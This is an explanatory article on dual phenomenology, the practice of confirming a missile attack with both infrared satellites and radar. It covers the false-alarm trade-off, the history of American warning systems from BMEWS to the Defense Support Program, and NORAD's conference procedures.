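# Dual phenomenology: confirming a missile attack with two different kinds of sensor

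## The rule and the two kinds of sensor behind it

Dual phenomenology is the rule that a warning centre should treat a missile attack as confirmed only when two sensors that respond to different physical effects have both detected it. Engineers use "phenomenology" here to mean the physical effect a sensor responds to. The two effects are nearly always the heat of the rocket exhaust, which satellites detect, and the missile's radar echo, which large ground stations detect once the missile is in flight.

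In 1980, after several false alerts in the American warning system, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the rule in two steps. Infrared satellites first detect the burning motor. Ground radars then track the missile as a solid object, which gives the warning centre a second source of data that depends on a different physical effect. The senators called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of long standing, and valued it mainly as a cross-check on ambiguous data. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, defines dual phenomenology as the detection of "the same launch" by sensors of more than one family, so alarms about two different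 objects do not count as confirmation.

Two infrared satellites that watch one launch site from different angles can locate a missile more accurately than one satellite can, but their agreement does not satisfy the rule because both detect heat. Satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions respond to a different effect, so they can supply a second report, but only after a warhead has gone off. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* lists these sensors as part of American attack warning, along with radars and infrared satellites.

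RAND notes that the United States and Russia both have warning satellites and warning radars. China has both too, according to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, as cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The American rule continued after the Cold War. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, measures warning coverage by the system's ability to detect launches with infrared and radar together, according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*.

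The missiles are of two main kinds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can start much closer to its target, and Marsh gives a flight time of roughly 9 to 12 minutes from waters off the American coast. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, assesses whether North America is under attack.

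Confirmation matters because a government may want to fire its own missiles before the attacker's warheads destroy them. Launch under attack means firing back after commanders judge an attack confirmed but before most of its warheads land. Launch on warning means firing back on the reports of warning sensors alone. Authors draw the line between the two in different places, and some treat the terms as synonyms. Marsh uses launch on warning when a president acts on one kind of sensor, and launch under attack when the president waits until both kinds have reported and the predicted impact point is on friendly territory.

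### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or miss an attack that is under way. Marsh calls a missed attack a Type I error and a false alarm a Type II error. Statisticians who take "no attack" as the starting assumption number them the other way round, so "missed attack" and "false alarm" are clearer terms.

False alarms and missed attacks trade off against each other because every detector needs a threshold. An infrared cell always registers some light, and a radar receiver always registers some noise. Engineers must choose how strong a signal has to be, or how many signals must arrive together, before the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches fainter or smaller attacks but lets noise trigger more false alarms, so raising it to prevent them means missing some attacks.

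Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon, put numbers on the trade-off for an invented system. It counts the launches that its sensors have detected in the past T minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches N. Some of the detections are false and arrive at random at an average rate r. A false warning then happens whenever a false detection arrives and exactly N − 1 others have preceded it within T minutes, which gives a false-warning rate of

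r × (rT)^(N−1) / (N−1)! × e^(−rT)

With 20 false detections an hour, T at five minutes and N at 11, the formula gives about 1.5 false warnings a year. Lowering N to 6 raises that to about 3,500 a year, or nearly ten a day.

Raising the threshold makes a real attack harder to detect. Suppose an enemy launches 20 missiles within the five minutes, and the designers want a 95 per cent chance of a warning. With N at 11, the sensors need to detect each launch with a probability of about 70 per cent. With N at 18, they need about 96 per cent, and an attacker could fire 17 missiles in five minutes without setting off the alarm. Turner's inputs are hypothetical, and the formula assumes that false detections are independent, which those caused by a bank of sunlit clouds may not be. But the tradeoff does not depend on the particular numbers. Turner remarks that the needs to detect an attack reliably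 and to avoid false warnings "work against each other", and treats this as common knowledge in the field.

Forty years later Strategic Command said much the same in its instruction. In the passage Hayes quotes, it describes the relationship between detection and false reports as adjustable, but says the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". The threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. For short-range missiles fired at troops in the field, commanders have chosen the fastest possible report and knowingly accept more false ones, since the usual response is to take cover or fire an interceptor. For an attack on North America, the instruction allows little error.

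Marsh writes that nobody can lower the chance of a false alarm without raising the chance of a missed attack, or the reverse. That holds for a single sensor with a fixed stream of data, but new data of a different kind can improve the tradeoff. If a radar will check every satellite report, the satellite's threshold can stay low, because the radar will find no echo for many of the resulting false reports. Under the rule, however, an attack that either sensor fails to detect goes unconfirmed.

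### How an infrared satellite detects a launch

An ICBM is typically a three-stage rocket whose motors burn in turn for several hundred seconds. By Marsh's figures, the missile reaches about 7 kilometres per second at an altitude of about 200 kilometres. The satellite can detect the missile almost only while the motors are burning, which is called the boost phase.

The burning fuel produces mostly water vapour and carbon dioxide, which, when hot, radiate strongly in narrow bands of infrared light around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how the choice of wavelength lets a detector pick out this glow against sunlight reflected from the Earth. The same two gases in the cold air near the ground absorb these bands, so sunlight that bounces off the sea or a low cloud loses most of its strength in them as it crosses the lower atmosphere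 twice. Through a filter that passes only these bands, the Earth looks dark and a rocket plume above the thick air stands out.

The filter also hides the missile while it is still low. A satellite first detects it at a height of 10 to 15 kilometres at 2.7 micrometres, and only at 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres. For a typical ICBM, a satellite using the shorter wavelength misses about the first minute of flight. The designers built this trade between the two errors into the optics, giving up the first minute of warning to avoid a flood of false alarms from sunlight.

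The American satellites that did this work from 1970 belonged to the Defense Support Program. They were in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth. Each one spun once every ten seconds around an axis pointing at the Earth, and each turn swept a fixed row of detector cells across the whole visible face of the planet. The row held more than 6,000 cells on the later models, according to the AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air Force teaching text. Each cell gave a signal proportional to the strength of the infrared source it passed over, and at any moment it covered a patch of ground about a kilometre across.

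Forden and his co-authors describe how the system turned that sweep into a report:

1. Electronics on the satellite removed the part of the signal that varied slowly across the scene, such as the glow of a large, even sheet of cloud, and kept the sharp changes.
2. They compared what remained with a preset threshold and sent everything above it to the ground, real and false signals alike. This came to about half of one per cent of the data collected.
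3. The system compared the light from each one-kilometre square with the light from the same square ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. A missile would usually have moved into another square by then, whereas most natural sources would hardly have moved, so the system discarded those that stayed put.

Hart and Goldwater report that the system also checked the infrared signature against those recorded from earlier Soviet launches. In Marsh's timeline, a first "quick look" report comes within about 30 seconds, and the system works out the missile's launch point and heading over the next minute and a half. CSIS's survey of American missile-defence sensors, *Sensors and Command and Control*, explains that the successor satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, can also stare at one area while they scan a wide territory, which helps them catch dimmer and shorter burns.

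After the motor stops, a small vehicle on an advanced missile carries the warheads onward and manoeuvres for some minutes more, but its engine has far less thrust and its exhaust is much harder to detect. It releases the warheads one by one on slightly different paths. They then coast without power for about 1,000 seconds, climbing to around 1,000 kilometres before they fall, and give off no hot exhaust for the satellite to detect. The satellite's data give the number of launches, the launch points and the general direction, but the satellite loses track of the missile before the last small manoeuvres determine where each warhead will land. Turner judged that any system that can report a launch but not its target has real value as an alert or as corroboration, but does not by itself solve the warning problem.

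### How an early-warning radar tracks a missile

An early-warning radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the part that a solid object reflects, so it does not need a flame to detect a missile. The delay of the echo gives the distance. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so an echo from an object 3,000 kilometres away returns after about a fiftieth of a second. The direction of the beam gives the bearing and elevation.

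The US Air Force built the PAVE PAWS radars, one example of such a station, to watch for submarine-launched missiles. The Space Primer describes a building with two sloping faces, each carrying about 1,800 small antenna elements. Computers steer the beam by controlling the energy fed to each element, so the antenna doesn't have to move. The radar can shift its focus in milliseconds, while a dish might need up to a minute. Together the two faces cover an arc of 240 degrees. The radar can detect an object the size of a small car at its full range of about 3,000 nautical miles (5,600 kilometres).

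A single radar echo shows only that something is there, so the radar measures the object's position repeatedly to get its speed and heading. Once the motors have stopped, a warhead above the atmosphere moves almost entirely under gravity, so a few accurate positions are enough to determine the rest of its path. The computers extend that path forward to predict the point and time of impact, and backward to estimate the launch point. This gives the warning centre an estimate of what the missile will hit, which the satellite could not provide.

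The radars work at ultra-high frequency. The CSIS survey notes that a radar in this band can follow objects over great distances at modest power but has little ability to tell a warhead from debris. As a result, Marsh writes, four or five missiles can look like thirty when fragments surround them.

The radar's other limit is the horizon. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. An object at height h comes into view when the line from the radar to the object just grazes the surface. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, the distance along the ground from the radar to the point beneath the object is then

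d = R × arccos( R / (R + h) )

For h = 1,000 kilometres the fraction is 6,371 / 7,371, or 0.864. The angle with that cosine is about 30.2 degrees, or 0.527 radians, and multiplying by R gives roughly 3,360 kilometres. The straight-line distance from the radar to the object is about 3,700 kilometres, well inside the range of a PAVE PAWS radar. The curve of the Earth therefore limits how far away the radar can detect an object at that height, and more transmitter power would not help.

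The distance shrinks quickly at lower altitudes. To detect a missile at 200 kilometres, about where an ICBM's motors burn out, a radar must be within about 1,580 kilometres. At 15 kilometres, where an infrared satellite can already detect the plume, it must be within about 440. All three distances are shorter in practice because hills block the beam and operators keep it a few degrees above the ground. The United States therefore placed the radars of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) far forward, in Greenland, Alaska and England. Even there, a radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs into view.

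### What can deceive each sensor

Each sensor responds to one effect, and anything else that produces that effect can be mistaken for a missile. Hart and Goldwater describe phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface that give infrared indications similar to those of a launch. The Strategic Command instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as background that operators must distinguish from a real event. It also states that the warning satellites detect jet afterburners.

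| Cause | Sensor it can deceive | Why it resembles a missile | What the other sensor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflected from high cloud | Infrared satellite | Bright point in the exhaust bands, above most of the air that would absorb it | No object in flight |
| Large fire on the ground | Infrared satellite | Strong, compact source of heat | No object in flight |
| Jet afterburner | Infrared satellite | Hot exhaust that moves | No object on a missile's path |
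| The Moon | Radar | Strong echo from above the horizon | No launch |
| Satellite in orbit | Radar | Fast object above the atmosphere | No launch to match it |
| Rocket body falling out of orbit | Radar | Fast object on a descending path | No launch to match it |
| Aurora | Radar | Electrically charged air that reflects radio waves | No launch |
| Research or test rocket | Both | It is a rocket | The same rocket |

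Two of the rows have well-documented cases. Hart and Goldwater report that on 3 October 1979 a radar at Mt. Hebo, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, picked up a spent rocket body that was close to falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and a coming impact. An infrared satellite could not have produced that false report, because the rocket's motor had long been cold. Sunlight reflected from clouds caused the best-known Soviet false alarm, on 26 September 1983. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the reflection from high clouds. Forden and his co-authors infer that the clouds acted as mirrors and reflected far more light than they would by the usual diffuse scattering. High clouds also defeat the wavelength filter, because there is little air above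 them to absorb the light. But they return no echo that a distant radar could mistake for a warhead in flight.

Few single causes deceive both sensors because the sensors detect different physical effects. Heat or light in the right bands can produce a false infrared signal even when no solid object is present. A false radar track requires something that reflects radio waves and appears to move like a missile, though it need not give off any flame. To deceive both, a natural cause would have to produce a glow at a plausible launch point and, some minutes later, a radar echo at the height and speed expected from that launch.

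Both kinds of sensor can correctly report a launch that is not an attack. Rockets carrying scientific instruments, satellite launchers and missiles on test flights all have hot exhaust and a solid body, so the two reports will agree. The predicted impact point, together with advance notice and context, distinguishes such a launch from an attack. Dual phenomenology can establish that a missile is in flight, but not what the people who launched it intended.

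Another exception arises when two separate sensors send their data through the same computer or communications circuit, where a single error can create false reports that appear to come from both. Turner warned in 1969 that false detections by different systems "may not be statistically independent".

### The order of detections

A satellite can detect a missile within the first minutes of flight, but a radar must wait for it to rise above the horizon, so the reports arrive in a fairly fixed order. Hart and Goldwater describe this order for a combined Soviet attack with ICBMs and submarine missiles. First, the satellites should detect every launch shortly after it happens. Within minutes, the PAVE PAWS radars detect the submarine missiles approaching either coast. Several minutes later, the BMEWS radars detect the ICBMs coming over the Arctic. Finally, a radar in North Dakota tracks the ICBMs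 near the end of their flight and helps establish the size and character of the attack.

Marsh estimates that the satellite report on an ICBM is complete about two minutes after launch, and that computers need another half-minute to classify it as a threat or not. Marsh puts the second detection, by radar, at 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, which leaves about 20 to 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight. For missiles from silos deep inside Russia, a time near 9.5 minutes is more plausible. At 5.5 minutes the motors have only just burned out, at a height of around 200 kilometres. A radar can see an object that low only within 1,580 kilometres, and all the BMEWS radars are farther than that from the silos.

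The radar report also has to fit the satellite report. Turner describes how this works for two systems that observe the same threat at different times. Computers use the trajectory measured during the boost phase to predict what the later sensor should observe. A close match verifies the event. A poor match leaves it only partly verified, or leaves two candidate pairings with no way to choose between them. Here again, loosening the criteria for a match produces more false verifications, and tightening them leaves more real events unverified. Marsh mentions that the display may show two launches when a satellite and a radar place a single launch in slightly different spots.

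An SLBM passes through the same sequence in much less time. Submarines can come close to the coast, and Marsh expects PAVE PAWS to pick up their missiles two to five minutes after launch, but when she works through the whole chain she uses the slower figures of 5.5 to 9.5 minutes for submarine missiles too. With those figures, the radar's confirmation of a missile on a 12-minute flight would arrive between 6.5 and 2.5 minutes before impact.

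## From radar alone to radar and satellites, 1960 to the 1970s

Until the late 1960s the United States relied on radar alone to detect incoming missiles. Officers who doubted a radar report had to check it against other data from the same radar, or wait to see whether a bomb went off. Infrared satellites were already under development when the first radar station opened, but they took another decade to enter service.

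### Radar with nothing to check it against

In June 1955 the US Air Force proposed three northern radar sites to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It shelved the plan, which was estimated to cost about $1.3 billion. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and within weeks the Air Force revived the plan as the BMEWS network. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an internal Air Force history, the requirement of 7 November 1957 was for a network that would run in all weather, aim for 100 per cent reliability, give at least 15 minutes' warning, and reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The Air Force was therefore worried about false alarms before it had built any stations, and it expected the radars themselves to reject them.

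The design included an internal check. A fixed antenna 165 feet high and 400 feet wide swept two flat fans of radio energy across the sky, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer would estimate a rising missile's path from its crossings of the lower and upper fans. A separate steerable dish would then track the object, which would weed out more false alarms and better predict where the missile would land. But the Defense Department capped spending on the first two sites and their display centre at $822.7 million. The first station, at Thule in north-west Greenland, opened at the end of September 1960 with four of the fixed antennas and no tracking dish.

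A few days later, on 5 October, the Moon rose into the beam and the radar picked up its echo. The display at NORAD went to level five, the highest alarm at the time. But the computers had not predicted any impact points, so NORAD's officers treated the alarm as false. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American long-range bombers and land-based missiles, also dismissed it, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a once-secret study by the Institute for Defense Analyses.

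Ray adds that the Moon took about 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper. No missile moves that slowly, so the delay would also have exposed the error, but only after the station's 15 minutes of warning had run out. The missing impact prediction was a good reason to doubt the alarm, but it depended on the same radar and computers that had raised the alarm.

After engineers stopped echoes from the Moon from reaching the computer, other false alarms followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas and test equipment in use on the receivers caused electrical interference, but it showed up in only one fan, so the staff at NORAD did not take it very seriously. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they are solid objects that pass through both fans. They set off alarms at Thule and at the second station, at Clear in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 kept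 satellite data from triggering the alarm. Ray writes that the network had resolved "the false alarm problem" by early 1962. But the engineers had removed only the causes they knew about, one at a time, so a new cause could still set off a false alarm.

Wainstein and colleagues explain that commanders could tolerate a doubtful warning in those years because the 15 minutes of warning served mainly to get waiting bombers off the runway. SAC could launch bombers on an ambiguous report and recall them if it proved false, but it could not recall missiles. A false alarm from a single radar could waste fuel and cause anxiety, and it might alarm the Soviet Union, but it did not force an irreversible choice.

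### Stopgap checks of the 1960s

The Bomb Alarm System, which the Air Force leased from Western Union, detected the heat and light of a nuclear explosion. Wainstein and colleagues describe three optical sensors within 11 miles of each protected site, each wired to a signal generator that reported by telegraph line to one of six control centres. The network covered nearly 100 places in the continental United States as well as the radar stations at Thule and Clear. Wainstein and colleagues date the Air Force's acceptance of the system to February 1961, while NORAD's history for the second half of 1962 gives 1 September of that year as the start of operations. The first date may refer to delivery by the contractor and the second to the end of testing.

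According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, the network was meant to tell leaders whether an attack had really happened, partly to help them avoid launching missiles by mistake. It could confirm that a warhead had gone off at a particular place but not that missiles were on their way, so it was of little use to a bomber crew with 15 minutes to get clear. It was more useful when a distant station fell silent, because an explosion and a broken cable both cut communications but only the explosion produces a flash. The network depended on the public power supply, and Wainstein and colleagues record that the network also had outages and false alarms.

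The Air Force also planned a more elaborate detector, and in February 1962 it hired General Electric to build a prototype around Washington. The prototype had seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors at four sites, so that one explosion could register as a tremor, a flash and a radio pulse. It applied the idea of checking one physical effect against another to explosions instead of missiles. By the end of 1962 the Air Force had sent the planned national version back for further study.

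SAC also kept a B-52 flying near Thule so that its crew could look down at the base and report by radio if the lines to the station went dead. On 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD and several BMEWS sites at the same moment. The staff believed the lines were independent, so they took the silence to mean either an extraordinary coincidence or an attack, and they prepared the alert force for take-off. Aircraft already in the air then reported no sign of an attack. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, and it had failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. The aircrews could settle the question because their radios did not depend on that relay.

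The bomber could itself cause a false alarm. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 on this duty crashed on the sea ice near Thule. According to a second-hand recollection that Wentworth contributed to a Cold War history website, the aircraft hit the cable of the Bomb Alarm System and triggered a false report of a nuclear explosion to the United States. The evidence is weak, and the Air Force museum's statement that the network closed in 1967 would rule the story out if it applies to Thule. But a crash closer to the base could have both cut the station's communications and removed the observer, which would have looked much like an attack to SAC headquarters.

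The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 exposed another gap, because the BMEWS radars faced north. The Air Force turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba and hastily adapted two more, at Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) notes that false warnings during the crisis remained virtually unknown for many years. The political scientist Scott Sagan reconstructed them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

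On the morning of 28 October, operators at Moorestown reported a missile launched from Cuba that would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The backup radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not working. The predicted time passed without a report of an explosion, and Moorestown explained the mistake. That afternoon the new station at Laredo mistook another satellite for missiles, and again the lack of any impact showed that the warning was false. In both cases the second source of evidence was the absence of an explosion, which was reliable but available only after a real warhead would have landed.

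Over-the-horizon radar was the first of the stopgaps that could check a missile report while the missile was still far away. The Air Force put high-frequency radio transmitters on one side of the Soviet and Chinese landmass and receivers on the other. The signals bounced repeatedly between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere. A missile that rose through this layer with its engines burning disturbed the signals, and the receivers detected this disturbance rather than an echo from the missile's body. Within five to seven minutes of a launch, the system could report the time, the rough location, and the type and number of missiles.

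Wainstein and colleagues report that in tests in 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches, or 94 per cent. These included all ten tests in 1967 of a weapon that went into a low orbit and could approach the United States from the south, which BMEWS did not cover. The system entered service in 1968. In its annual report for fiscal year 1968, the Department of Defense (1971) still called BMEWS the primary means of detecting an attack and the new radar a supplement.

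From 1968, the United States could compare two different physical effects of the same missile, three years before its first working Defense Support Program satellite. The new system could confirm a launch but could not determine where the missile was going. Because both systems sent radio waves through the upper atmosphere, a severe disturbance there might have affected both. The Air Force retired the new system in 1974, after the satellites had taken over the work.

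There was no such second check on warnings of submarine-launched missiles. Eight modified air-defence radars on the coasts gave three to seven minutes' warning of them, according to Wainstein and colleagues, and this interim network did not become fully operational until 1971.

### The slow arrival of infrared satellites

Scientists had proposed infrared detection years before the Thule radar opened. Richelson (2013) begins the story with a US Navy laboratory's measurements of rocket flames in 1948, in *Space-Based Early Warning*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary. In 1955 two RAND researchers, William Kellogg and Sidney Passman, examined ways to detect an ICBM by its heat and suggested that a satellite might be able to do it. By November 1958 the Air Force had a programme called the Missile Defense Alarm System, or MIDAS. A January 1959 plan called for 20 satellites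 at 1,000 miles, and another later that year called for 12 at 2,000 miles.

The doubts were mostly about whether the satellites would work. Critics feared that sunlight and clouds would hide a missile's exhaust or be mistaken for it. In March 1959 a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers concluded that there was not yet a case for building the system. In April 1961 the *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* by ODDR&E, the Pentagon office in charge of research, grouped BMEWS, MIDAS and over-the-horizon radar together under early warning. That November a group chaired by Jack Ruina, the head of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, reported that nobody could predict whether a useful version of MIDAS would exist within ten years.

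In June 1962 Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, warned the Air Force not to deploy a working MIDAS system under the cover of research launches. In August, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the Air Force to drop all plans to deploy it. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's development command, objected and questioned McNamara's view that early warning would matter less in the future. In December, 11 days after the sixth MIDAS satellite was lost when its booster broke up, McNamara's deputy Roswell Gilpatric repeated that an operational system would be unwise. He argued that several other methods might together provide the warning expected from MIDAS, at less risk.

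The Air Force launched MIDAS 7 on 9 May 1963 and scheduled test flights of Minuteman and Polaris missiles for it to observe. Its sensor detected each one, showing that a satellite could detect missile launches. MIDAS 9 repeated the success later that year. The Pentagon still did not deploy the system because it had doubts about the cost and about whether the satellites could do other jobs, such as detecting nuclear explosions.

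In 1966 the Air Force launched three more MIDAS satellites to show that they could last six months, detect submarine-launched and medium-range missiles, and locate launch points to within eight to ten miles. A booster fault ruined the first mission, but the other two succeeded, and at least one of them detected the very dim exhaust of a Soviet submarine missile. In all, the Air Force made twelve MIDAS launches between 1960 and 1966, three of which never reached orbit. MIDAS remained a research programme and never gave continuous coverage of the Soviet Union.

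Its successor, the Defense Support Program, used the much higher geosynchronous orbit, from which each satellite could watch its part of the Earth continuously. The first satellite, launched on 5 November 1970, failed to reach its proper orbit. The second reached its orbit in 1971 and watched for Soviet and Chinese launches. Two more satellites then reached orbit, giving the United States a constellation of three.

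According to the National Security Archive, NORAD began in 1972 to connect its warning systems into an "interlinked system" at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. One staff could then routinely compare infrared and radar reports of the same missile. The link also made every report depend on the same set of computers, which caused the false alerts of 1979 and 1980.

### Did the false alarms cause the rule?

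The dates do not support the common account that the false alarms of the early 1960s led the Air Force to demand a second kind of sensor. The Air Force had already named MIDAS, planned a constellation and launched two test satellites when the Moon triggered the alarm at Thule. The alarm did not speed up the program either, since McNamara dropped the plans for deployment less than two years later. The engineers at Thule responded to false alarms by modifying the radar.

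NORAD's requests in the following years fit the common account less well. NORAD's history for the first half of 1964 records that the command wanted BMEWS to be a "high-credence, high-confidence system", so it asked for a tracking radar at Clear to lend credibility to the detection radars there and serve as a backup. It was seeking confirmation from more radar. In January 1964 it also issued a separate requirement for a system to detect launches, but for other reasons. It argued that Soviet missiles might fly over the Antarctic and hit North America undetected, and that a launch detector would give the earliest possible information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the country needed warning from every direction but did not endorse the requirement.

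The other great attraction of satellites was longer warning. BMEWS gave about 15 minutes, and a satellite could raise that to as much as 27. The Space Review weighs this gain against doubts that persisted even after the successful tests of 1966 about whether satellites were worth their cost compared with radars.

Wainstein and colleagues, who had access to secret records, give a third reason for the satellites and rank it above the extra minutes of warning. The satellites would give the president better information for choosing a response. By the 1960s American war plans offered him choices, such as whether to strike only the enemy's nuclear forces or to spare the government in Moscow. Exercises showed that with radar alone he would have to choose knowing little more than that some number of warheads was coming, roughly when and where they would land, and perhaps which country had fired them.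 The satellites were expected to show how large an attack was, what it was aimed at, and whether one or two explosions were an accident or the start of a salvo. Wainstein and colleagues call this information the "chief attraction" of the satellites in the 1960s and say that it remained so when the satellites entered service.

Confirmation was nevertheless one of the expected benefits of infrared satellites. Wainstein and colleagues write that the satellites would add "correlative evidence" from an alternative system and so make the other sensors more credible. Later accounts of MIDAS also trace to Ruina's 1961 review the idea that a satellite could confirm a BMEWS alarm and lower the risk of a war by mistake. Turner's 1969 paper on matching the reports of two systems shows that analysts had studied the problem in some detail before the first Defense Support Program satellite flew. The long-standing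 fear of false alarms was one motive for funding a second kind of sensor, but the main motives were warning time, coverage and a clearer picture of the attack.

The earliest documented use of the phrase "dual phenomenology" is in the Senate report that Hart and Goldwater submitted on 9 October 1980. They used the term as if their military briefers already knew it, so it probably circulated inside the Air Force or NORAD in the 1970s. Documents from the 1960s show that the two kinds of sensor were separate programmes that competed for money, although Hart and Goldwater's description of the rule as a "design feature" suggests that they were planned as a pair from the beginning. McNamara's Pentagon treated other warning methods as a reason not to build the satellites. The cross-check became a routine part of warning only after both kinds of sensor were working and reporting to the same place,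 which puts its practical start in the early 1970s.

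## From first detection to a declared attack

In the American system, a warning passes up through a series of telephone conferences. More senior people join at each one, usually with more sensor evidence available. Hart and Goldwater described the conferences as they worked in 1980. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction covers a later period, but the released version has many passages blacked out.

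### Who receives the data

In 1980 four command posts evaluated warnings: NORAD in Colorado, SAC headquarters in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The infrared satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which detect submarine-launched missiles, sent their data straight to all four. All other radars, including those of BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed its results to the other three.

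In a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD. In an ICBM attack, the satellite data arrived by both routes but the BMEWS report came only through NORAD, so the other posts depended on NORAD for the second kind of evidence that dual phenomenology requires. Marsh gives the same description in one passage but writes in another that the Pentagon centre and its backup received only NORAD's summary. If the second passage is right, only SAC could see the satellite data independently of NORAD.

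Inside Cheyenne Mountain, specialised centres helped NORAD's commander judge a report. According to Marsh, the Missile Warning Center called the sensor site to ask whether it had really registered a launch. The Space Center checked the object against more than 4,000 known to be in orbit. The Solar Center reported any unusual activity on the Sun, and the Intelligence Center added relevant information, such as notice of a scheduled test. The commander combined all this into one assessment and stated whether confidence in it was high or low.

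The call to the sensor site can show that a false report arose in a computer or communications line between the sensor and the display. But if a satellite has mistaken sunlight for a rocket, the site's own screen would show the same false report. Detecting that error requires a different kind of sensor, as in dual phenomenology, or knowledge of where the Sun was at the time.

NORAD's commander judged whether an attack was under way but did not direct the response to it. Hart and Goldwater asked whether one command should do both, since SAC already managed the warning sensors. They found almost no formal study of the question and nobody who wanted to merge the two jobs, and they recommended keeping the jobs separate.

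### The three conferences

| Conference | Who takes part | What they compare | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts, and NORAD's commander | The first sensor's report, the sensor site's own display, known satellites, solar activity, intelligence | The commander dismisses the report or takes it further |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same evidence, plus the second sensor's report if it has arrived | Steps to protect the forces |
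| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | NORAD's assessment and its stated confidence | The president may order a launch |

Any of the four duty officers could call a missile display conference. In 1979 NORAD held 1,544 routine ones, about four a day, to deal with harmless detections or changes to a sensor's position or settings. It held another 78, about three every two weeks, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 it held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats.

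A threat assessment conference followed if NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible. Hart and Goldwater list four of them in 1979 and the first half of 1980, with causes that ranged from a falling rocket body to a faulty computer chip. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference when the senators reported in October 1980, and Marsh could still write the same in 1985. Marsh also obtained a longer run of counts from NORAD:

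| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, 999 possible threats led to six threat assessment conferences and no attack conference. The system clearly discarded most false indications early. But neither Hart and Goldwater nor Marsh recorded how many of the 999 were dismissed because a second kind of sensor detected nothing, so the counts don't show how much dual phenomenology contributed. They also don't show how quickly a real attack would have moved through the same stages.

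Marsh attributes the roughly sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference. A change in procedure may partly explain why there were no threat assessment conferences after 1980. By 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site had no launch on its own display, whereas before 1981 such reports had gone further.

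No comparable figures for recent years are public. Hayes cites an estimate that Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which runs the infrared satellites, detects between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. On a day of heavy fighting in a regional war, the number can reach the hundreds.

Test launches go through the first part of the same process. Even when the Intelligence Center has given notice of a test, the computers treat it as an unknown launch and calculate where the missile will land. Once they predict an impact in the open ocean, NORAD's commander has no reason to call a threat assessment conference, but the sensors keep tracking the missile to collect data.

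Judgement matters most when the report is of a single missile. Marsh points out that a massive launch is easier to recognise as an attack, while a report of one missile could result from a fault, a natural event or an accident. If NORAD reported a single incoming missile with high confidence, the president would face an extremely difficult decision, even though both kinds of sensor agreed.

### Steps taken before confirmation

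The military starts to protect its forces well before it has confirmed an attack. At the start of June 1980, SAC's orders required the duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. A threat assessment conference triggered further steps, including preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off.

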